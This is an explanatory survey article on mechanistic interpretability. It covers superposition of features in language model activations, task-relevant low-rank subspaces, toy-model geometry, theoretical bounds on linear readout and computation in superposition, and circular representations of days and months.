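# Superposition and Task-Relevant Subspaces in Language Model Representations

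## Activations, features and superposition

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Along the way, it produces long lists of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's output from these internal numbers and the arithmetic that connects them.

A model's activations are lists of numbers with a fixed length, a few thousand in a mid-sized model. Yet models appear to track many more properties of a text than that, such as its language, subject and tone, and whether a quotation is still open. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the representations of these properties overlap in the same dimensions. Other experiments on similar models have found that a single task can depend on a very small subspace, sometimes one or two dimensions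 out of thousands.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The splits differ between models. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which needs four tokens for the word "Colosseum". A language model looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings information into the vector at each position from earlier positions only. A small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To produce a longer text, the model appends its new token to the prompt and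 runs again.

An activation is the vector a model holds at one layer and one token position. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) worked with two models of typical size. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, and Google's Gemma-4-12B has 48 layers and activations of 3,840 numbers. A ten-token prompt therefore yields 360 layer activations in Qwen3-8B, each a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

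Layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. The running total at each position is the residual stream, a picture that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If h(0) is the starting vector and a(k) and m(k) are the outputs of attention and MLP in layer k, then the activation after layer n is

h(n) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(n) + m(n).

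The formula leaves out a rescaling step, as does the version in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers say that layers "read from" the stream and "write to" it. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

An MLP typically has four times as many internal units, or neurons, as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already contributed outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. The 2021 paper also points out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the model's matrices to match would leave the outputs exactly the same. No single coordinate of the stream is therefore special, which is a reason to look for meaning in directions instead.

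### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input or computation that the model represents, such as "this text is French". The linear representation hypothesis, a common working assumption, is that each feature has its own direction in activation space and that an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The best-known example comes from older word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

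The dot product of an activation with a feature's direction gives the text's score for that feature. It is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. Suppose activations had only three dimensions and the direction for French were u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The dot product of the activation (5, 0, 2) with u would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 3, so the text would score 3 for French.

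The dot product of two vectors of length 1 equals the cosine of the angle between them and measures their overlap. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). Vectors with a small overlap are nearly orthogonal. Luisto (2025) calculates in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* that an overlap between −0.1 and 0.1 corresponds to an angle between 84 and 96 degrees.

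Researchers disagree about how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. The strong form, that every feature is a direction, is false in general. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is well supported but hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is definite only when it specifies the model, the layer, the data and the exact feature. Their example is a network trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first tried linear readouts for "black stone" against "white stone", which were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. Readouts for "my stone" against "your stone" were right 99 percent of the time, which showed that the network did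 encode the stones linearly, but by whose they were rather than by color.

### Subspaces, rank and projection

Some features need more than one direction to represent them. A subspace is a flat part of the space, such as a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart, and its rank is the number of independent directions that span it. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the part of the vector that lies in that subspace.

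In the example above, the projection of (5, 0, 2) onto the line through u is 3 × u = (1.8, 2.4, 0). Subtracting this from the original vector leaves a remainder of (3.2, −2.4, 2), whose dot product with u is zero. Adding a second direction, (0, 0, 1), turns the line into a plane of rank 2. The projection is now (1.8, 2.4, 2) and the remainder is (3.2, −2.4, 0).

Experimenters often measure activations from a reference point rather than from zero, because an activation of all zeros is unusual. Kean and Boix-Adsera use the mean activation over a neutral body of text. If that mean were (1, 0, 1) and the activation (6, 0, 3), the difference would again be (5, 0, 2). Keeping only the part of the difference along u, called retention, gives (1, 0, 1) + (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (2.8, 2.4, 1). Removing only that part, called ablation, gives (1, 0, 1) + (3.2, −2.4, 2) = (4.2, −2.4, 3).

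### Superposition and interference

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, but vastly more that are almost orthogonal. Superposition means representing more features than the space has dimensions, using directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its present form and demonstrated it in very small networks. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models.

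When feature directions overlap, a reading of one feature also picks up other active features. This error is called interference. If an activation contains feature u at strength a and feature v at strength b, its dot product with u is a + b(u · v), where the second term is the interference. For example, let v = (0, 0.6, 0.8) represent "this is a recipe". Its dot product with the French direction is 0.48, so an English recipe with v at strength 2 scores 0.96 for French, although the true value is zero.

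Overlap is less of a problem in high dimensions than in three. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d (Svozil, 2025, *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*), which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. With that overlap, the recipe would shift the French score by about 0.03. These small errors accumulate when many features are active. If k features of similar strength are active at once, the typical total error is about √(k/d) of the signal. In 4,096 dimensions, that is a tenth of the signal for 40 active features, about half for 1,000, and as large as the signal for 4,096. These figures assume random directions; learned ones can line up so that the errors add instead of partly cancelling. Overlap is therefore tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that only a few of the many possible ones are active on any one input. On this estimate, the error in a reading depends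 much more on how many features are active together than on how many the model can represent.

A nonlinear readout can recover features more accurately than a dot product. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share a single number: one adds 1 to it, and the other subtracts 1. Setting negative values to zero recovers the first feature, and flipping the sign before doing the same recovers the second. This fails only when both features are active and cancel, which happens on one input in ten thousand if each is independently active on one in a hundred. A linear readout of the same number can never account for more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

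Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but this can happen without superposition. When two features lie in orthogonal directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't overlap or interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions, and also require that some readout can recover the features to a stated accuracy. Overlap is not always just a source of interference. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that the overlap between related features reflects their relation in meaning.

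Superposition in this sense is different from quantum superposition and from the "task superposition" of *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), which concerns a model's output when a prompt mixes examples of several tasks.

"Dense" is more confusing because it has two meanings in this subject. Dense packing means many features per dimension, while a dense feature is one that is active on a large share of inputs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) uses the second meaning for units of a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time) that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Some of these units track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, which always has some bearing on whether a full stop comes next. Packing depends on sparsity, so dense packing works best for features that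 are active on few inputs. "Frequently active" is a clearer term for features that are active on many.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier or regression model trained to predict a feature from activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in a readable form, but the model may not use it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change an activation and observe the effect on the output.

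Patching replaces an activation, or the part of it in a subspace, with the corresponding value from another run. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". If copying one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run makes the model answer "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. Ablation removes the part of an activation inside a subspace to test whether the model depends on it. Retention keeps only that part and removes the rest, which tests whether the subspace is sufficient.

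Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its output in an intended way. Lee and colleagues recount a well-known case in which strengthening a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model's text focus more on the bridge. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that feature directions are rarely exactly orthogonal in practice, so steering along one can also change others.

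Many of the relevant experiments concern in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples or instructions in the prompt without any change to its weights. Given three lines such as "hot: cold", "tall: short" and "early: late", a model will often continue with opposites.

### Three claims

The findings suggest a picture with three parts, each of which is a claim of its own:

1. Models pack features with overlap, more of them than there are dimensions.
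2. For a given task, a small part of the space is enough.
3. The prompt determines which part is in use.

A task subspace is a low-rank subspace that carries what a model needs for one task, and the definition requires an intervention to show this. Kean and Boix-Adsera report that two dimensions at one layer of Qwen3-8B are enough for judging simple arguments, and *Talking Heads* describes a three-dimensional subspace through which earlier layers of GPT-2 pass information to later ones. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) argues that such a subspace must carry information about the task, so a direction that only steers the output does not qualify. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that the representation of a task changes as the context progresses.

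None of the three claims implies another. A model could pack its features tightly and still need several hundred dimensions for every task. A small task subspace is not evidence of packing, because a model with fewer features than dimensions, all of them orthogonal, could answer a yes-or-no question using a single direction. If the same two dimensions carried the answer to a task in every prompt, the model would have small subspaces without selection by context. Selection by context doesn't require small subspaces either, because a prompt might switch the model between parts that are each a thousand dimensions wide.

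If features overlap, a task subspace also contains small parts of features that other tasks use. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has about 2 percent of its length in any given plane, so ablating a rank-2 subspace removes a little of nearly every feature in the model. Other tasks can easily tolerate a loss that small, so the fact that they still work after the ablation does not show that the subspace contained nothing they use.

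## How many features fit in one layer

The interference estimates so far assumed random feature directions, but training adjusts them. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied which arrangements training produces in toy networks small enough to inspect completely. Later work has proved limits that hold for every possible arrangement.

### The toy model

The input is a list x of m feature values. The experimenters generated these values themselves, so they knew the true features, which nobody does for a language model. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the m values into a vector h with d dimensions, where d is smaller than m, and then tries to rebuild them:

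h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The encoder W is a matrix with d rows and m columns, where column i is the direction of feature i. The decoder takes the dot product of h with each of these directions, adds a constant (the bias, b), and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the squared error (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², weighted by the importance of feature i and summed over inputs and features.

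One experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network kept the five most important features, gave each its own dimension and dropped the other 15, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, the network did the same when all features were always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. The less important features were the first to share a dimension, initially in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions.

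Storing another feature lowers the loss because the network can rebuild that feature, but it also raises the loss through interference. In a network without a ReLU, the interference always raises the loss by at least as much as the extra feature lowers it. A ReLU can remove some of this interference. If only feature i is active, with value t, the reading for an inactive feature j is t times the overlap of the two directions, plus the bias. If the overlap is negative, the ReLU turns the reading into zero, which is the correct value. If the overlap is slightly positive, a negative bias can push the reading below zero, so the ReLU turns it into zero too. When features are very sparse, most inputs with any active features have only one, so this case dominates the loss.

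### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, in which two features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The ReLU decoder, which reads them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), goes wrong only when both are active, so the mean squared error for each feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so the share of variance that the decoder explains is

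R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.89 for features active on one input in ten, 0.99 for one in a hundred and 0.999 for one in a thousand.

The limit of one half for linear decoders comes from the squared correlation between f₁ and h, which is the best R² they can reach. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), which gives

R² = (p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)) = 1/2

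for every p. The first feature is absent both when h is 0 and when h is −1, and no sloping straight line gives the same answer for both. Shi and colleagues draw a practical warning from this: a poor score from a linear probe does not show that a feature is missing.

The alternative is to store only the first feature and always decode the second as zero. The total squared error is then p, compared with 2p² when the features share a number. When p is 0.01, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, or below one third if the decoder uses the dropped feature's average instead of zero.

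Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Each network dropped the second feature, gave it the only dimension, or stored both features in opposite directions. The transitions between these outcomes were abrupt.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which makes each overlap −1/2. If one feature is active with value t, the three dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2, which the ReLU turns into t, 0 and 0. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

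In a larger experiment, the networks had 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues divided the number of dimensions by the number of features the network had learned. One might expect this ratio to fall smoothly as the features became sparser, but it stayed at 1 and then at 1/2 over wide ranges. To see what individual features were doing, they calculated the share of a dimension that each one had:

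Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In an opposite pair, each feature scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and in the triangle, 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, each matching a regular shape.

| Shape formed by the directions | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
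|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In the first three shapes all overlaps are negative, so the ReLU alone removes the interference from a single active feature. Neighbors in a pentagon overlap by +0.31, so the network also needs a negative bias. The shapes often occupied mutually orthogonal subspaces, so features in one shape did not interfere with features in another. Even copies of the most crowded shape in the table would fit only 80 features into 30 dimensions.

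These arrangements depend on the features being alike. In a network with five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane, making one feature rarer drew the others toward it. Past a certain point, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Correlations between features also change the shapes. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the neat geometry was partly specific to their model. Shi and colleagues report that a related toy model with a different training objective forms one large overlapping block where the ReLU model forms small shapes.

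The benefit of overlap has firmer support. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved bounds for a close variant of the network that has no bias and replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. If each feature is active with probability p, a network with orthogonal directions or without the nonlinear step can reduce the loss by at most order p × d. A network with both overlap and cubing can reduce it by order p × d³ when p is below about 1/d³ and there are more than d³ features. With ten dimensions, that is about 100 times as much, ignoring constants.

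### Storing a feature and reading it linearly

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that an activation is a sum of scaled feature directions, as described earlier. The second, linear accessibility, is that for each feature, the activation's dot product with some fixed vector gives the feature's value to within a small error ε. Linear accessibility matters because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a dot product, so it can use a linearly accessible feature in one step.

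If at most k of m features are active at once, how many dimensions does a layer need so that every such combination can be read?

If the decoder may be nonlinear, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover k active features out of m. This result comes from compressed sensing, a theory developed in signal processing in the mid-2000s for recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Since features outnumber dimensions, many sets of feature values would produce the same activation. A decoder called basis pursuit picks the set whose absolute values have the smallest sum. For suitable feature directions, including random ones, this is exactly the original set. However, basis pursuit has to solve an optimization problem for every activation, which a single dot product cannot do.

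Garg and colleagues proved that k² log m dimensions are enough for linear readout, up to a constant that depends on the permitted error, and that at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are needed, again up to a constant. The table shows values of the three formulas, using natural logarithms and ignoring all constants.

| Features | Active at once | Enough for nonlinear readout | Necessary for linear readout | Enough for linear readout |
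|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 216 | 1,400 | 5,500 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 355 | 2,400 | 8,300 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1,600 | 35,000 | 207,000 |

Having a thousand times as many features increases the number of dimensions required by only about half to two thirds. Having five times as many features active at once multiplies the number of dimensions required for linear readout by 15 to 25. In both settings, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as few are active together.

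The proof's constants are large, so for a million features, 20 of them active, and a permitted error of 0.5, the guarantee needs roughly 90,000 dimensions. The guarantee covers the worst possible combination of features, and typical combinations are much easier to read linearly. By the earlier estimate of √(k/d) for random directions, 20 active features of unit strength typically produce interference of about 0.07 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. A rule that counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5 would almost never make a mistake on such an input, even across a million features. In the worst case, the 20 active features are those that overlap most with the feature being read, all in the same direction. Among a million random directions, those 20 overlaps would average about 0.07 each and add up to 1.4, which is more than the signal itself. How well linear readout works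 in a real model therefore depends on which features tend to appear together.

### Why the bounds hold

Garg and colleagues prove that k² log m dimensions are enough by using random vectors. They set each entry of a feature's vector to +1/√d or −1/√d by coin flip, and use the same vectors for reading. The chance that two such vectors overlap by more than μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m² pairs, so once d exceeds a multiple of (log m)/μ², there is a good chance that no pair overlaps by more than μ. Setting μ = ε/k turns this requirement into a multiple of (k² log m)/ε². At most k features are active, and each adds at most ε/k of error to a reading, so the total error is at most ε.

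The lower bound has to cover every arrangement, including those that use different vectors for storing and reading. The proof starts from an m × m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the response of feature i's probe to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 for the probes to work. The matrix has rank at most d, because every entry is a dot product of two d-dimensional vectors. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, the matrix must therefore contain an off-diagonal entry larger than ε/k.

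One such entry would cause little error, so the proof applies the theorem again to smaller groups of features. Every group of about m/(4k) features must contain an interfering pair. By Turán's theorem, a classical result about networks of points and lines, there are then enough interfering pairs that at least one probe responds to 2k other features by more than ε/k each. At least k of those responses have the same sign. An input that activates only k features with same-sign responses pushes the reading more than ε away from zero, even though the feature being read is absent.

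Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probes does not lower the requirement when the task is to tell whether a feature is on or off. These steps never reverse the order of two scores, so any feature they can separate was already separable with a threshold. The ReLU was essential in the toy model because that result uses a looser standard of success. The toy decoder fails whenever both features are active, but its average error stays small because this is rare. The bound for k = 2 requires a correct answer in that case too.

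### Representation vectors and probe vectors

Garg and colleagues call the vector that a feature adds to the activation its representation vector, and the vector used to read the feature its probe vector. The two can differ, because interference depends on the overlap between one feature's probe vector and another's representation vector, so two representation vectors may overlap heavily without causing any error.

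Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), an overlap of 0.6. The probe vectors (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy" recover both strengths exactly, since each is orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector. A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 3 has the activation (3.8, 2.4). The first probe gives 3.8 − 1.8 = 2, and the second gives 1.25 × 2.4 = 3.

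A feature can be read accurately even when its representation vector is almost orthogonal to its probe vector. One example starts with a set of nearly orthogonal vectors, used as both representations and probes. It adds one large shared vector to all the representation vectors and another, nearly orthogonal to the first, to all the probe vectors. The representation vectors then all point in almost the same direction. This requires long vectors, which would also amplify any noise in the activations. If all the vectors have length 1 and the error is small, a feature's two vectors must be nearly the same, and different features must be nearly orthogonal.

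In real models, a probe and a steering vector for the same feature can therefore point in different directions without either being wrong. This also explains why a sparse autoencoder can use one set of weights to detect a feature and another to write it. People have argued over which set gives the "true" direction, but under this framework both have a role.

### Computing with stored features

A layer also has to produce new features, such as "this is a French recipe" from "this text is French" and "this is a recipe". Garg and colleagues point out that a layer can apply only as many probes as it has neurons. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, an MLP of the usual size has about 16,000 neurons, too few to give each of a million stored features its own neuron. Computation in superposition means computing more features than there are neurons by using each neuron in several computations.

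Elhage and colleagues trained a small network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The exact method takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can compute only 20 features exactly. When the features were sparse, the trained network shared neurons between features and approximated more than 20. In one pattern they traced, a neuron received feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and fed their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. Each feature came out at the right strength, but B leaked into A's output at a quarter of its strength, and A leaked into B's output at four times its strength. A second neuron pushed B's output below zero whenever A would have interfered, and the final ReLU set that negative value to zero.

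*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the task of computing AND for every pair of m yes-or-no features. A single neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but with a separate neuron for each pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. The paper's construction instead shares neurons among pairs. It connects each neuron to a random selection of features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it responds when at least two of its features are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair then indicates whether both are active. If they are, every neuron in this group responds. If they aren't, a neuron in the group responds only when other features activate it, which is rare for sparse inputs, and averaging dilutes the effect.

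The number of neurons needed grows roughly as √m, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. This growth rate describes behavior for very large m and doesn't predict the size of a real network. In the easier version of the task, where the inputs are not in superposition, the bound contains the eighth power of a logarithm. Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

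Two other results in the same work affect how to interpret probes. A wide enough network with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable, so a successful probe for "French and recipe" does not show that training built that feature. Also, a probe may separate two features by a margin so thin that no MLP layer could make their AND separable. Hänni and colleagues therefore require readings close to 0 or 1. For computations over many layers, they add layers that correct accumulated errors, and researchers have since tested for this kind of error correction in real models.

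*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. The lower bound comes from counting the parameter settings needed by a network design that can compute any requested list of m features. The same m features can be listed in m! orders, and each order needs different settings, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which is about m log m. A layer with n neurons has about n² parameters, and if each holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least of order √(m log m). Ignoring constants, computing a million features takes at least about 3,700 neurons, while storing them takes about 14 if only a few are active at once.

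Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that nearly reaches this limit. When each input feeds only a few outputs, each output AND gets its own random set of neurons. The network routes the two relevant inputs to that set, adds them and subtracts 1. Overlap between the sets creates noise, so a further step averages over each set and applies a threshold to remove it. The construction's guarantee assumes at most two active inputs, and the resources needed grow exponentially with the number of active inputs. Working with Dan Alistarh, Adler and Shavit later found the same routing in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

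The construction by Hänni and colleagues computes about m²/2 ANDs with only about √m neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the bound applies to a design that must be able to produce any requested list of ANDs, whereas the all-pairs network computes one fixed collection.

### The dispute over compressed computation

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) described a network that seemed to have learned to compute in superposition. It had 50 neurons and was trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. It reached a lower loss than a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the other 50. They called this compressed computation and suspected that it might differ from computation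 in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than they expected.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network placed its 100 features along random, slightly overlapping directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection copied the input to the output. Together, the overlaps and the residual connection made the training target equivalent to ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes a little of each feature into the others. The 50 neurons could lower the loss by fitting this mixture. The advantage disappeared when they set M to zero, and a network already trained with M lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without M. Up to a point, a larger M gave a larger advantage. They did not fully work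 out how the original network worked, and a solution they built by hand from M alone reproduced only part of its advantage.

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), which shares an author with both earlier studies, removed the residual connection and used the fourth power of the error as the loss instead of the square. This gives large errors more weight. An error of 1 on half the features and 0 on the rest produces about the same squared loss as an error of 0.7 on all of them, but about twice the fourth-power loss. With the new loss, the 50 neurons computed all 100 functions about equally well, and the loss was about 26 times lower than for the best solution without superposition.

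The trained weights follow a simple pattern. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features, much like the random selections in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by taking the neuron values produced by one feature and placing them on the neurons belonging to another. In every pair they tried, the network's strongest output was then the second feature. A simplified version of the network, with the same sets but only three adjustable numbers for all its weights, had a loss just 13 percent higher than the original. Interference still reduced the outputs to an average of only 81 percent of their correct size, because shrinking them also reduces the leakage into inactive features.

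Whether the network shared its neurons among the functions depended on the loss. It did so with every loss exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8. With squared error, the same network computed 50 of the functions and ignored the other 50, although squared error had been enough to produce superposition in the storage experiments of Elhage and colleagues.

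## How related features are arranged

In most of the toy networks, features were active independently of one another, but features of real text are correlated. A page that mentions December, for example, is more likely than most to mention Christmas. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia text to find out how such correlations affect the arrangement of feature directions.

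### Words that occur together

The experimenters kept the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out function words such as "the" and "of". Each training example was a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, recorded as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that showed which words appeared in it. This kind of list, called a bag of words, ignores word order and repetition. The words were the features, so the experimenters knew the true features, as in the toy model, but the correlations between them came from real writing.

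Before the ReLU, the network's reading for word i in a list f is

|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the word's direction, bᵢ is its bias and the sum runs over all the other words. That sum is the interference. If the words are independent, it is noise. If the words that overlap with word i also tend to appear alongside it, the sum is high when word i is present, so it adds to the signal. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

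Suppose two words always appear together and have to share one dimension. Giving them opposite directions, which works well for rare independent features, would fail every time because the two words would cancel. If both directions are 1/√2 instead, each word's reading is f₁/2 + f₂/2. This is correctly 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent, even without a ReLU. Now suppose the second word sometimes appears alone. Both readings are then 1/2, even though the first word is absent. A negative bias followed by the ReLU can remove this false reading, but it also weakens the readings when both words are present.

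The shared direction also needs smaller weights. In this example, the squared lengths of the two directions add up to 1, whereas those of two separate directions of length 1 would add up to 2. In general, the total squared length needed is about the number of features if a ReLU filters out interference, but only the number of dimensions if the model relies on correlations alone. Weight decay, a common training rule that penalizes large weights, therefore favors constructive interference.

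Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features modeled on the months, with neighbors in the cycle often active together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six or more, it switched to opposite pairs, which need one dimension per pair. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own dimension.

The Wikipedia network also placed the months in a circle. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and this pattern is enough to produce a circle in the raw data. Principal components are the orthogonal directions along which a set of points varies most. The first two showed a circle both for the month columns of the data and for the directions learned by a network with 1,000 dimensions. A decoder without a ReLU recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were orthogonal.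 "Christmas" lay near December, so the presence of "December" strengthened the reading for "Christmas". The contributions of all 12 months nearly cancelled, so a text that listed every month did not produce a false "Christmas".

Words about the Beatles illustrate both mechanisms. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network recovered almost nothing. In real passages, the R² was above 0.5, and the surrounding words improved the recovery of "Beatles" in 81 percent of the passages that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal for it. However, constructive interference alone was rarely enough to recover a word. In a network with 800 dimensions, only the 522 most frequent words reached an R² of 0.5 with a linear decoder, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder.

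The effect depends on the training conditions. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by topic, such as sports or science, and the science cluster had smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but weight decay restored them. Longer blocks of text strengthened the effect, because they contain more words that belong together. As the number of dimensions grew, some groups of words lost their structure before others. The months became nearly orthogonal while the rarer Roman numerals still lay in order.

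Words that the network represented poorly, with an R² below 0.3, still clustered by topic, because the network represented them mainly through directions they shared with related words. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and a month circle in a two-layer transformer, even though they had trained it on an artificial task, listing the words that had appeared so far. They do not have a complete theory of when constructive interference outweighs filtering.

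### Circles of days and months

Researchers had already found the circles in language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They excluded combinations of simpler features, such as latitude and longitude if the two vary independently, or dog breeds if only one is active at a time.

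Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B to search for multidimensional features such as circles. An autoencoder needs many latents with overlapping directions to cover a circle, so they grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the principal components. In GPT-2, one group showed the days of the week in a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Clear cases were rare, although the search produced 1,000 groups in GPT-2 alone. The researchers could not tell whether there were few such features or whether their method missed them.

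They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Correct on days (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can hardly do either task. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the activation at the token for the starting day or month. They trained a probe to map the activation to a point on a circle, (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7) for day a. They then moved the point to the position of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer depended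 mainly on the angle.

Two dimensions were therefore enough to specify the starting day, but not for the whole task, since the average still contained whatever the prompts had in common. The experiment also did not show how the model adds the two days. A natural guess is that it rotates the point around the circle, as small networks trained on modular arithmetic do.

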